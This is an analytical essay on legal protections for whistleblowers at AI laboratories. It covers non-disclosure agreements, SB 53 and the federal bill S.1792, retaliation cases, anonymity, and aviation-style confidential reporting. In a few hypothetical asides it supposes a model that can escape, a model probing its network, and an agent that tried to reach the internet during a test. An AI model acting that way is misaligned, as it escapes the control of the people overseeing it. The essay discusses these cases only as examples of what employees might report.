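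On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual (NBC Los Angeles). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. In its statement, OpenAI did not promise that everyone could take part in future share sales. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked.

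Kokotajlo's equity was safe, but he still had to obey the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. When he helped publish the "Right to Warn" letter in June, his only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might explain why the charges felt so thin.

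### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 a letter to the chair of the SEC became public. It came from one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers who had recently filed a formal complaint, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Luskin lists the main allegations about OpenAI's agreements:

1. They made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
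2. They required the company's approval before an employee disclosed information to federal authorities.
3. They required employees to keep violations confidential.
4. They made employees give up any reward for whistleblowing.

Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint on 1 August. In his letter to Altman, Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. The number of requests would have been useful to know, although a low number could have meant either that few employees had concerns or that few dared to ask.

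OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. The SEC has not announced any action, and AIWI found no public record of an outcome. The agency normally keeps its inquiries confidential, so the lack of an announcement does not mean it dismissed the complaint.

### Anthropic's change of terms

Anthropic's standard severance agreements had similar non-disparagement terms, which drew public discussion in July 2024. According to AIWI, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June. He said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

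The Future of Life Institute later gave Anthropic full marks for stating explicitly that no such agreement can prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10 on the same measure, while Meta and xAI scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

These promises are voluntary. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's retreat did not change the law, so other laboratories could still propose equally broad terms. They think a court might refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can deter people even when the company would lose.

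### The legal limits

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids any action that impedes a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering contractor, $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss their interviews without its lawyers' permission, although the agency knew of nobody the warning had stopped from contacting its staff.

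The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy firm, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's agreements did much the same. Sayidali and colleagues report a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. That penalty, against J.P. Morgan Securities, concerned agreements with clients rather than staff.

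Rule 21F-17 covers only securities violations, which limits its use to our engineer. This limit may matter less as the laboratories move towards the stock market, because a listed company has to tell investors much more about its risks and so has more opportunities to mislead them. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a public offering, a week after Anthropic announced the same step (Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*).

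The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include it in a court filing under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality contracts with employees and contractors, or lose the right to claim extra damages and legal fees from someone they failed to tell.

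This immunity applies at private companies, but it has two gaps. It does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, because that is not a "suspected violation". The Act also refers to trade-secret law rather than contract law, so a company could still try suing for breach of an NDA. The Act does not permit anyone to access files they have no right to see.

California's SB 53 goes further for the people it covers. Labor Code section 1107.1 bars frontier developers from making, adopting or enforcing a policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, including a report about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. A rule requiring employees to get the company's permission first would probably also violate this ban. Former staff may not count as covered employees. This matters because a company could present a restrictive agreement after someone's last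 day, as OpenAI's 60-day deadline shows.

The federal bill, S.1792, provides that the rights it grants may not be "waived or altered by any contract, agreement, policy form ...". It also bars companies from using arbitration agreements signed in advance to keep whistleblowers' claims out of court. SB 53 has no such ban, and federal arbitration law would probably override one.

| Legal limit | Who can rely on it | Does it apply to a private laboratory? | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? |
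|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation | Yes | No, unless the company misled investors about the danger |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone reporting a suspected violation in confidence to an official or a lawyer | Yes | No |
| SB 53 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Yes | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic |
| S.1792, not yet law | Current and former employees and, on most readings, contractors | Yes | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |

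None of these laws would stop a laboratory from asking departing staff never to criticise it in the press, as long as the clause left them free to make protected reports. The laws therefore have the least effect on the ban on criticism, the part of OpenAI's agreement that caused the most outrage.

Another weakness of the federal bill is that its ban on waivers helps only after someone has spoken. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) recommends that Congress copy Rule 21F-17 and forbid any agreement that "could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict" protected reports. It cites a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that sweeping NDAs deter reports even when no court would enforce them. Employees often don't know this. That is a good reason to punish companies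 for writing such clauses, since otherwise they lose nothing by including them.

### The companies' case for secrecy

AI laboratories have strong reasons to keep secrets, and some of those reasons concern safety. Anyone who copied a model's weights could run the model without paying to train it and could remove its safeguards, and the laboratory could never get the copy back. Someone who thinks a model is dangerous should therefore want its weights under very strict control.

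Spies and competitors are a real threat to AI companies. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room (Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). The charge is unproven, but a company facing such threats cannot let each employee decide which documents to take home. A thief can claim to be a whistleblower, and the company may not learn that the claim is false until a competitor has the information.

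The law also gives companies a reason to be strict about confidentiality, because it protects a trade secret only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. And researchers may write more frankly about a model's failures if they don't expect their drafts to appear in the press.

All this justifies a firm NDA, but not a ban on repeating public facts. The better argument for a non-disparagement clause is that two sides settling a dispute may both want to stop attacking each other. That is reasonable if the promise is mutual and the company pays something extra for it. The equity OpenAI offered its departing staff was not extra, because they had already earned it.

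Even an ordinary NDA gives a laboratory a lot of control over what outsiders know. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The Hugging Face attack showed that this is true mainly of incidents with no outside victim.

### A carve-out and a test

A carve-out is a clause that exempts certain disclosures from the rest of an agreement. One that respected the companies' reasons for secrecy could read:

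1. You may tell a public authority, or your own lawyer, about anything you reasonably believe to be a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the danger breaks no law.
2. You do not need our permission, and you do not have to tell us before or afterwards.
3. You may show them confidential documents that you already had permission to see and that they need to understand your concern. Do not send model weights, source code, passwords or working instructions for causing harm. Tell the authority where we keep them.
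4. You may criticise us in public if you do not reveal confidential information.
5. We will not cancel your equity, or stop you from selling it, because you used these rights or refused to sign them away.
6. You may take a dispute about these rights to court.
7. If anything else you have signed conflicts with this clause, follow this clause.

Classified information would still need separate treatment, because a company cannot waive the government's rules.

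In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, a company misrepresents a test that found its new model capable of devastating cyberattacks. Suppose the evaluator who ran the test wants to send the full report to California's attorney general. The carve-out permits this, but the appendix contains a working attack on an electricity company's software. The evaluator has to remove the appendix and say where the original is, so that investigators can demand it and arrange to store it safely.

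The carve-out offers no defence to an evaluator who leaks the report to a newspaper. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect such a disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This is a change for two of those colleagues, Ganz and Koch, whose guide for legislators advised against protecting public disclosure. Few companies would offer this protection in their own agreements, because it would leave one employee to judge what is safe to publish.

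Under the current draft, if someone else leaked the report, the company could still insist that the evaluator keep the findings confidential, even after millions of people had read them. The fourth term should therefore add that information stops being confidential once it is widely available, unless the person speaking leaked it. This would not let the evaluator confirm that the report is genuine, because doing so would reveal something new. If the company falsely denies that the report is genuine, the evaluator can report the denial to the attorney general as well.

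The other fault appears when the company looks for the leaker, as it is entitled to do. An investigator asks everyone who had access to the report whether they gave it to anyone outside the company. An honest answer from the evaluator would reveal that they had confidentially contacted the attorney general, despite the promise that they need not tell the company. The second term should add that the company will not ask about contacts with authorities or lawyers, and that staff may leave such contacts out of their answers. The investigator could still ask about journalists and competitors.

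## Retaliation and how it is proved and remedied

A company can write a fair agreement and still punish someone for using it. A person who claims retaliation generally has to establish three things:

1. They made a protected report.
2. They suffered a harm, such as dismissal.
3. The report was at least part of the reason for the harm.

The causal link is usually the hardest part to prove. Few managers record that they are firing someone for complaining, and most people who have held a job for long have done something that could justify dismissal. The person must also show that someone who influenced the decision knew about the report.

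### Forms of retaliation in the AI industry

CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) lists common forms of retaliation under California law: firing, demotion, cuts to pay or hours, harassment and reassignment to undesirable roles. The federal bill, S.1792, also lists threats, suspension and blacklisting, and covers harm done "directly or indirectly".

At an AI laboratory, a researcher's shares may be worth far more than their salary. A company can take this money away by dismissing the researcher shortly before the shares vest, without having to cancel any. Jacob Coxon gave up his shares by leaving Anthropic two months before they started to vest. Dismissal on the same day would have caused him the same loss, even with his salary paid in full.

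Removal from a project is harder to recognise as punishment. Safety researchers need computing power and access to unreleased models, and a manager can end their work by giving both to another team, without changing the researchers' titles or pay. Managers also move resources for ordinary reasons, so a researcher may struggle to show that anything unusual happened.

Foreign staff also have their visas to worry about. An engineer on an H-1B, the main American work visa for specialists, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. The engineer can worry about this even if no manager mentions it.

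A lukewarm reference can be enough to blacklist an engineer who reports a safety concern, since only a few companies train the most capable models and their senior researchers often know each other. The law mostly restrains the former employer. S.1792 binds only those who pay the engineer for work, so a rival laboratory that hears about the report and declines to interview the engineer has probably not violated the bill. SB 53 leaves a similar gap because it protects covered employees and does not mention job applicants.

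### The two steps of proof

Most private employment in the United States is "at will", meaning either side can end it at any time without a good reason. If no law protects the engineer's report, the company can usually fire them for making it, even if it admits that was the reason.

A whistleblower statute changes this. Suppose a covered employee warns California's attorney general about a catastrophic risk, and the laboratory dismisses them six weeks later for poor performance. Under the text of SB 53 that FindLaw reproduces, a court would proceed in two steps:

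1. The engineer must show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. They have to show only that this is more likely than not, and the report need not have been the main reason. Useful evidence includes the timing, managers' messages, a sudden drop in performance ratings, and milder treatment of colleagues with similar records.
2. If the engineer succeeds, the laboratory must show that it would have dismissed them anyway "for legitimate, independent reasons". It needs clear and convincing evidence, which roughly means that its account must be highly probable.

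The burden of proof can decide a close case. Suppose the jurors agree that the report contributed to the dismissal, but think there is a 60% chance that the laboratory would have dismissed the engineer anyway. The engineer would lose if they had to prove that they would not have been dismissed without the report. They win under SB 53 because the laboratory must show that it is highly probable it would have dismissed them anyway, and 60% is well short of that.

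S.1792 uses the same two steps, taken from a federal law that protects airline workers who report safety problems. The EU Whistleblower Directive favors the employee more. Once someone shows that they made a protected report and suffered a harm, the court presumes that the two are connected, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". Since 2024, California's general employment law has also presumed retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of certain protected activity, although the employer can rebut the presumption. The section that SB 53 added contains no such presumption.

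| Rule | What the employee must prove | What the employer must then prove |
|---|---|---|
| At-will employment without a whistleblower statute | Usually has no claim | Nothing |
| SB 53 | A protected report contributed to the harm | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway |
| S.1792, not yet law | A protected report contributed to the harm | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway |
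| EU Whistleblower Directive | A protected report and a harm | Duly justified grounds for its action |

The best reason for putting so much of the burden on the employer is that it has the evidence. It knows who made the decision, what they wrote to each other and how it treated other people. For example, OpenAI said it had dismissed the three safety researchers in October 2026 after a "thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, adds that the company cited another breach of trust, which the researchers' statements did not mention, and did not say whether it had told them what that breach was. A company can make such claims in a public statement without giving evidence, but in court OpenAI would have to produce it if the researchers first proved that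 a protected report had contributed to their dismissal.

### Murray v. UBS

The most important recent case about the first step involved Trevor Murray, who wrote research on bonds backed by commercial mortgages for UBS in New York. Regulations required him to work independently of the bank's traders. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told a supervisor that two traders were pressing him to publish reports that supported their strategies. UBS dismissed him about a month after the second complaint.

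Both sides had a plausible story. Murray had received excellent performance reviews, while UBS said it had dismissed him in a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of jobs (Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (2025)). The bank had also lost $2 billion to a rogue trader in London a few months earlier. A large round of layoffs can be a legitimate reason for dismissing someone, but it can also be a cover for retaliating against an employee who complains.

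Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law that protects employees of listed companies who report financial misconduct. The act uses the burdens of proof from an airline-safety law. S.1792 would use the same burdens for AI, so the courts' interpretation would matter to AI workers if the bill passed. A jury awarded Murray $903,300 in 2017. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, overturned the verdict in 2022 because the judge had not told jurors that Murray needed to prove "retaliatory intent".

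On 8 February 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. It held that Congress had meant the two-step framework to be "plaintiff-friendly" and that an employee need not prove hostility. Under the ruling, a research director who dismisses the engineer to reassure investors who had heard about the report cannot use admiration for the engineer as a defence.

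Murray then lost his verdict again, over a different phrase. The trial judge had told jurors that the complaints were a contributing factor if they "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), two of the three judges found this too broad. They thought "tended to" might lead jurors to ask whether complaints generally get people fired, rather than whether Murray's had helped get him fired. They also objected to "in any way". A report could affect how a dismissal happens without making it more likely, for example if the company asks a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing the whistleblower.

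The distinction is logical but may not often change the result. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether "UBS" included people who had contributed only passively to the decision, with an attitude like "I'm not fighting for him". This is a realistic way to retaliate during layoffs. If a supervisor would normally have defended Murray but kept quiet because of the complaints, and Murray lost his job as a result, then the complaints helped to cause the dismissal even on the narrower definition.

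Murray asked the Supreme Court to review the case again. In his petition, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), he counted eight other federal appeals courts that had adopted the wider definition. In November 2025, the justices declined to hear the case. According to Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al*, the trial judge ordered a full retrial on 19 February 2026, then dismissed the case three weeks later because the two sides had settled.

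If S.1792 became law in its current form, an AI researcher in New York could have to meet a stricter test than one in San Francisco, where the federal appeals court is among those that have used the wider wording. California's state courts would decide what the same words mean in SB 53. Congress could avoid the disagreement by defining "contributing factor" in the bill.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

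OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, after he had written the memo on the company's security described earlier. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel two months later, he said that human resources had warned him for sharing the memo with board members. The company later accused him of leaking information because he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI. He said he had removed anything sensitive and only wanted feedback, and that colleagues often did the same. He also claimed the company told him that the security memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned.

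OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. It also disputed many of his claims about its work, including his description of its security.

The law in 2024 would probably not have protected the memo. SB 53 did not yet exist, and the state's general whistleblower statute covers violations of law, but poor security is not always illegal. The memo would have a much better chance of protection under S.1792, because a weakness that could let a foreign government steal advanced AI fits the bill's definition of a security vulnerability. But the bill protects reports to a supervisor, or to someone "working for the employer" who can deal with the problem, and a court might not count an outside director as either. The brainstorming document would have no protection of its own, because the bill does not cover reports to outside researchers.

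If a court accepted that the memo was protected, the remark Aschenbrenner describes would be strong evidence at both steps. It would show that the memo contributed to the dismissal, and it would suggest that he would have received only a warning for the document alone, the opposite of what OpenAI would have to prove. But the remark is Aschenbrenner's recollection of what the company told him. Without a record or a witness, he would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as the earlier warning, and the months between the memo and the dismissal would weaken his case.

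OpenAI's best evidence would be how it treated other employees. Its explanation would look strong if it had dismissed staff who sent similar documents to outsiders but had never criticised its security, and weak if colleagues really did share such drafts without consequences. Neither side has published enough to settle this.

### The dismissal of January 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of its product policy team, which writes the rules for how people may use its products. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, which summarises a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, Beiermeister had told colleagues that she opposed a planned mode for sexually explicit conversations. She also thought the company's safeguards against child exploitation content were too weak, and that it could not reliably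 keep adult material away from teenagers.

OpenAI dismissed an executive, who had opposed ChatGPT's "adult mode", after a leave of absence. Thubron's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* reports that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, an accusation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI denied that her dismissal was linked to her objections and said that she had made valuable contributions.

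Beiermeister might have trouble with the first element. An adult mode is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Her warnings about children could qualify under California's general whistleblower statute only if they concerned a suspected breach of law and reached someone with authority over her or the power to fix the problem. According to the published accounts, she spoke to "colleagues", who may or may not have had that authority or power.

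On causation, Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost nobody could prove that Beiermeister's dismissal was retaliation. The short gap between her objections and the dismissal is some evidence of it. Under the law that protects federal civil servants, an employee can show that a report contributed to a punishment by proving that the official knew about the report and acted soon afterwards. Neither SB 53 nor S.1792 has such a rule, so a court would want more evidence. That could include whether the male colleague complained before or after Beiermeister objected to the launch, whether the people who investigated her had an interest in the product, and what happened to others who opposed it. According to Thubron, an advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked OpenAI to reconsider, but its members' experience would reveal little about how the company treats its own executives.

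A court might not have to decide whether Beiermeister had discriminated against anyone. At the second step, it would ask whether OpenAI would have dismissed an executive who faced the same allegation but had supported the launch. OpenAI might have done so even if the allegation was false, provided that it honestly believed the complaint after a proper investigation. But if OpenAI normally responded to such conduct with a warning, it could lose even if the allegation was true.

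Lawsuits sometimes make this kind of evidence public. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a claim in California state court by an engineer who says he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in xAI's chatbot, Grok. If the case goes to trial, both sides will have to testify under oath about why he lost his job. Many such cases settle before then, as Murray's eventually did.

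### Reports made to prevent a justified dismissal

Employees can misuse these rules too. Suppose an engineer has missed deadlines for months and learns on Monday that their manager will dismiss them on Friday. On Tuesday they send the attorney general a safety report. The dismissal now comes three days after a protected report and looks like retaliation.

The burden of proof deals with this case fairly well. If the manager had made and recorded the decision before the report, the report did not contribute to it, and the engineer's claim fails at the first step. If the manager was still undecided, the company may have to rely on the second step, where earlier performance reviews and warnings would help it. Under SB 53, a temporary court order protecting an employee also does not stop the developer from dismissing them for unrelated conduct.

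The company would have more trouble if its reasons were good but its records were poor. A manager may have decided weeks earlier to fire the engineer but told nobody. That decision is hard to prove to a high standard, so some managers will keep a poor performer rather than risk a lawsuit. Others will start recording every late arrival as soon as somebody files a report, which lets a dishonest company build a case after the fact. Courts should therefore give more weight to records made before the report than to records made afterward.

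Protection should not depend on the employee's motives. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* says S.1792 excludes disclosures that are intentionally false or in bad faith. It is right about intentionally false disclosures, since nobody reasonably believes something they know to be untrue. The claim about bad faith needs qualifying, because the bill's test of reasonable belief doesn't depend on why the person reported. An engineer who resents their manager may still be right that a model can escape, and the public needs that warning just as much.

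Under the airline-safety procedure that S.1792 borrows, if the Department of Labor finds a complaint frivolous or in bad faith, it can order the employee to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. This will do little to deter someone on an AI researcher's salary, but a higher penalty could also deter people with honest but uncertain claims.

### What a successful employee gets back

| Remedy | SB 53 | S.1792, not yet law | EU Whistleblower Directive |
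|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstatement | Not in the new section, but possible under other California law | Yes, with the same seniority | Depends on national law |
| Back pay | Not in the new section, but possible under other California law | Twice the amount owed, with interest | Part of full compensation |
| Damages | Available through a lawsuit | Compensatory damages | Full compensation, under national rules |
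| Legal fees | The court may award them to an employee who wins | Yes, including expert witnesses | Depends on national law |
| Injunctions | Temporary orders, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law | No specific provision, but courts may order any "appropriate remedy" | Temporary relief during the case |
| Time limits | None in the new section; generally three years for a lawsuit | For a lawsuit, six years from the violation or three from learning the key facts, and never more than ten | Depends on national law |

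Reinstatement is a less useful remedy in a fast-moving field. A researcher who returns after three years may find that the project has ended and that nobody uses the methods they knew. They would also depend on managers they had just defeated in court. S.1792 guarantees their seniority but does not mention their research area, computing budget or access to unreleased models.

Back pay replaces lost wages. S.1792 doubles it but does not define it, so the size of an award depends on whether back pay includes shares. Suppose a fired researcher earned $400,000 a year, loses $2 million in shares that would have vested over the next two years, finds no other work, and wins after two years. The doubled award is $1.6 million if back pay means only salary and $5.6 million if it includes the shares. In the first case, the researcher has to seek the shares separately as damages. A court would also have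 to choose a date for valuing shares in a private company whose price may have risen several times during the case.

Damages can in principle cover a ruined career, but someone has to estimate what that career would have been worth. At the time of his trial, Murray was working for an hourly wage in a grocery store and asked for $3 million (Claims Journal's *UBS Whistle-Blower Retaliation Win Overturned on Appeal* (2022)). The jury awarded him less than a third of that. A young AI researcher who has published little would have even less evidence of what they might have achieved. Damages also can't get them back into a field whose few employers have heard that they are trouble.

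Without an award of legal fees, many people could not afford to sue. When Murray's verdict was thrown out in 2025, UBS no longer had to pay $1.77 million towards his legal bills, almost twice what the jury had awarded him (Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025)). Lawyers may wait years for their fees and then not get them, so they are likely to turn down good but uncertain claims.

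Fines do little to discourage large companies from retaliating. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's Labor Commissioner can impose at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation, a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of SB 53. Even for the smallest of the large frontier developers, that is only about 0.002% of a year's revenue. Companies have more to fear from the employee's lawsuit and the publicity.

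Under S.1792, an employee must complain to the Department of Labor and wait 180 days for a decision before suing. The six-year timeframe that Legal 500 refers to applies only to the lawsuit. The airline-safety procedure that governs these complaints gives employees 90 days to file, and the bill does not clearly replace this deadline. A researcher who spent four months looking for a new job before calling a lawyer could therefore lose their claim. The sponsors could fix this by writing a longer deadline into the bill.

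An early injunction may be the most useful remedy for an AI researcher, because it can prevent losses that a court would struggle to repair later. Under SB 53, a judge deciding on a temporary order must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal by the company does not suspend the order. If the order keeps the researcher in their job, their shares continue to vest, their visa remains valid and they keep up with the research. But the researcher would have to find a lawyer and gather enough evidence within weeks of the dismissal, while the company holds most of the documents.

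## Anonymity and financial rewards

Remedies for retaliation usually come after the damage is done. An engineer who reports a safety concern is safer if the company never learns who they are. If it does find out, a financial reward could make up for some of what the engineer loses.

### Anonymity and confidentiality

A report is anonymous when even its recipient doesn't know who made it, and confidential when the recipient knows the reporter's name but keeps it secret. If an engineer signs a warning to California's attorney general and asks the office to withhold their name, one careless official can still expose them. Leaving the name off prevents such a leak but gives the office less reason to believe the warning.

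Anonymity can also weaken a later claim of retaliation, because a manager who had correctly guessed the name could deny knowing about the report.

In a small team, the company may be able to work out who made a report, whether it was anonymous or confidential. Suppose the report quotes a log of the model probing its network, and the company's records show that six people opened that log. Two were on holiday and three had argued that the test was safe, so the company can make a good guess. Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, was identified in a similar way after she sent a news site a classified report on Russian interference in American elections in 2017. According to the FBI's affidavit, an audit found that six people had printed the document, and that only Winner had emailed the site from a work computer.

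An authority can reveal a reporter's identity through its requests for evidence. If its first letter to the company demands only the test log that the reporter described, managers will ask who knew about that log. A careful investigator would request the logs of many tests at once.

An engineer can use an anonymous messaging system, such as the EU's secure inbox, to explain which details would identify them. The system hides the sender's name but not identifying details in the message, and it offers little protection to someone who logs in from a work laptop.

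A lawyer can pass on a report and confirm that the client works at the laboratory without naming the client. The SEC requires whistleblowers to use this arrangement for anonymous tips that might earn a reward, and they must tell the agency who they are before it pays.

The lawyer or the authority can also remove identifying detail, for example by giving the week of a test instead of the hour. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), the agency usually removes the name of the case and even the percentage it paid from its published reward decisions, because these could help someone identify the whistleblower. But a vague report is harder to check, so the engineer's lawyer might give the investigator the exact log in confidence and agree on a vaguer description for any letter to the company.

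If only three people saw a safety result, even heavy editing of the report may not hide the reporter's identity. A laboratory could protect reporters better by letting more staff read safety results, though this would make its secrets harder to keep.

### A study of thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at what motivates whistleblowers and what happens to them. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the motives. Where information was missing, they gave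 a range. The lower figure assumes that none of the unclear cases had the feature in question, and the higher figure assumes that all did.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%), and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. At least 87% had a moral motive and at least a third had a grudge, so at least a fifth had both.

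Only four people, or 13%, sought anonymity. They were Thomas Tamm, who spoke to *The New York Times*; the source of the Panama Papers; Chelsea Manning, who leaked to WikiLeaks; and Winner. All four were anonymous at first, but Manning and Winner later lost their anonymity.

These figures describe famous cases, and Beri and Baker warn that the 13% is unlikely to hold for whistleblowers in general. Someone who stays anonymous makes a poorer news story and is less likely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. The figure for retaliation may also be too high, because a dramatic dismissal attracts reporters. The sample may be unusual in other ways too, since at least 90% of the people in it were insiders, compared with about 62% of SEC award recipients in fiscal 2024.

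The sample also contains only successful whistleblowers. At least 43% feared retaliation and reported anyway, but the study cannot show how many others the same fear silenced. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by recording earlier failed reports in each case and by looking at colleagues who kept quiet. The sample is so small that, even if it represented all whistleblowers, four out of thirty would be consistent with a true share from about 5% to 30%.

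Beri and Baker recommend that a future AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. Four cases can't provide much support for this, but the basic argument, that an employer can't punish a whistleblower it can't identify, doesn't depend on them.

### Aviation's confidential reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in April 1976, protects people in American aviation who admit their own mistakes. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pays for most of it but asked NASA to run it because NASA has no power to enforce the rules (FAA's *NASA Reporting*). By May 2017, the system had received more than 1.3 million reports, according to NASA (2017).

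The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains the procedure. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and nearly collides with another aircraft:

1. The pilot sends NASA an account of the incident. The form has a separate strip for the pilot's name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime, an accident or an urgent hazard, and can contact the pilot with questions.
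3. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the pilot, without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything in the report that could identify the people involved.
4. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and publishes what it learns from the reports.

The pilot now holds the proof of having reported. The FAA may still hear about the mistake from someone else and find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

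1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unfit to fly.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
4. The pilot can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

Reports of crimes and accidents get no such protection. NASA forwards them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached and tells people not to send them. The FAA says that nobody has breached the confidentiality of other reports while NASA has managed the system.

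A similar system could collect reports of near misses from AI laboratories, such as an agent that tried to reach the internet and failed only because a server was down. The laboratories compete with one another, so they would need to trust whoever received the reports. NASA bars its analysts from ongoing employment with the FAA or airlines, and draws on retired controllers and mechanics as well as active and retired pilots. Independent experts on the most capable AI models would be harder to find, because many of the people who know these models best work for a laboratory or own shares in one.

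The source of a report would also be harder to hide than in aviation. Many flights could fit the description of a near collision, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and a description of an unusual test could identify both the company and the team. The organisation might have to wait until it had similar reports from several laboratories, then publish only what they had in common. It would need a faster route for urgent dangers and would have to remove technical details that could help a competitor.

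Each laboratory would have to let its staff send confidential information to the organisation, and promise not to search for the sender or discipline anyone for an honest mistake reported in time. The FAA can offer pilots protection from penalties because it controls their licences, but AI engineers mainly have their employers to fear. If only some laboratories made these promises, their staff would supply most of the reports, and competitors would learn from those reports without making the same promises.

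Such a system would suit an engineer whose team had overlooked a hole in its test environment. It would be much less useful if managers knew about the hole and went ahead anyway, because an authority can't investigate a report that no longer identifies the company.

### Rewards from the securities regulator

The SEC pays whistleblowers who voluntarily provide original information about securities violations, if the information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. They receive between 10% and 30% of the money the agency collects. The share can rise if the whistleblower gave a lot of help or used the company's internal channel, and fall if they delayed reporting unreasonably or took part in the misconduct. For most smaller awards, the SEC presumes a share of 30%.

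| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tips from whistleblowers | about 24,980 | about 27,000 |
| Tips from the same two people | over 14,000 | about 12,000 |
| People who received awards | 47 | 48 |
| Total awarded | over $255 million | over $60 million |

The figures for fiscal 2025 come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

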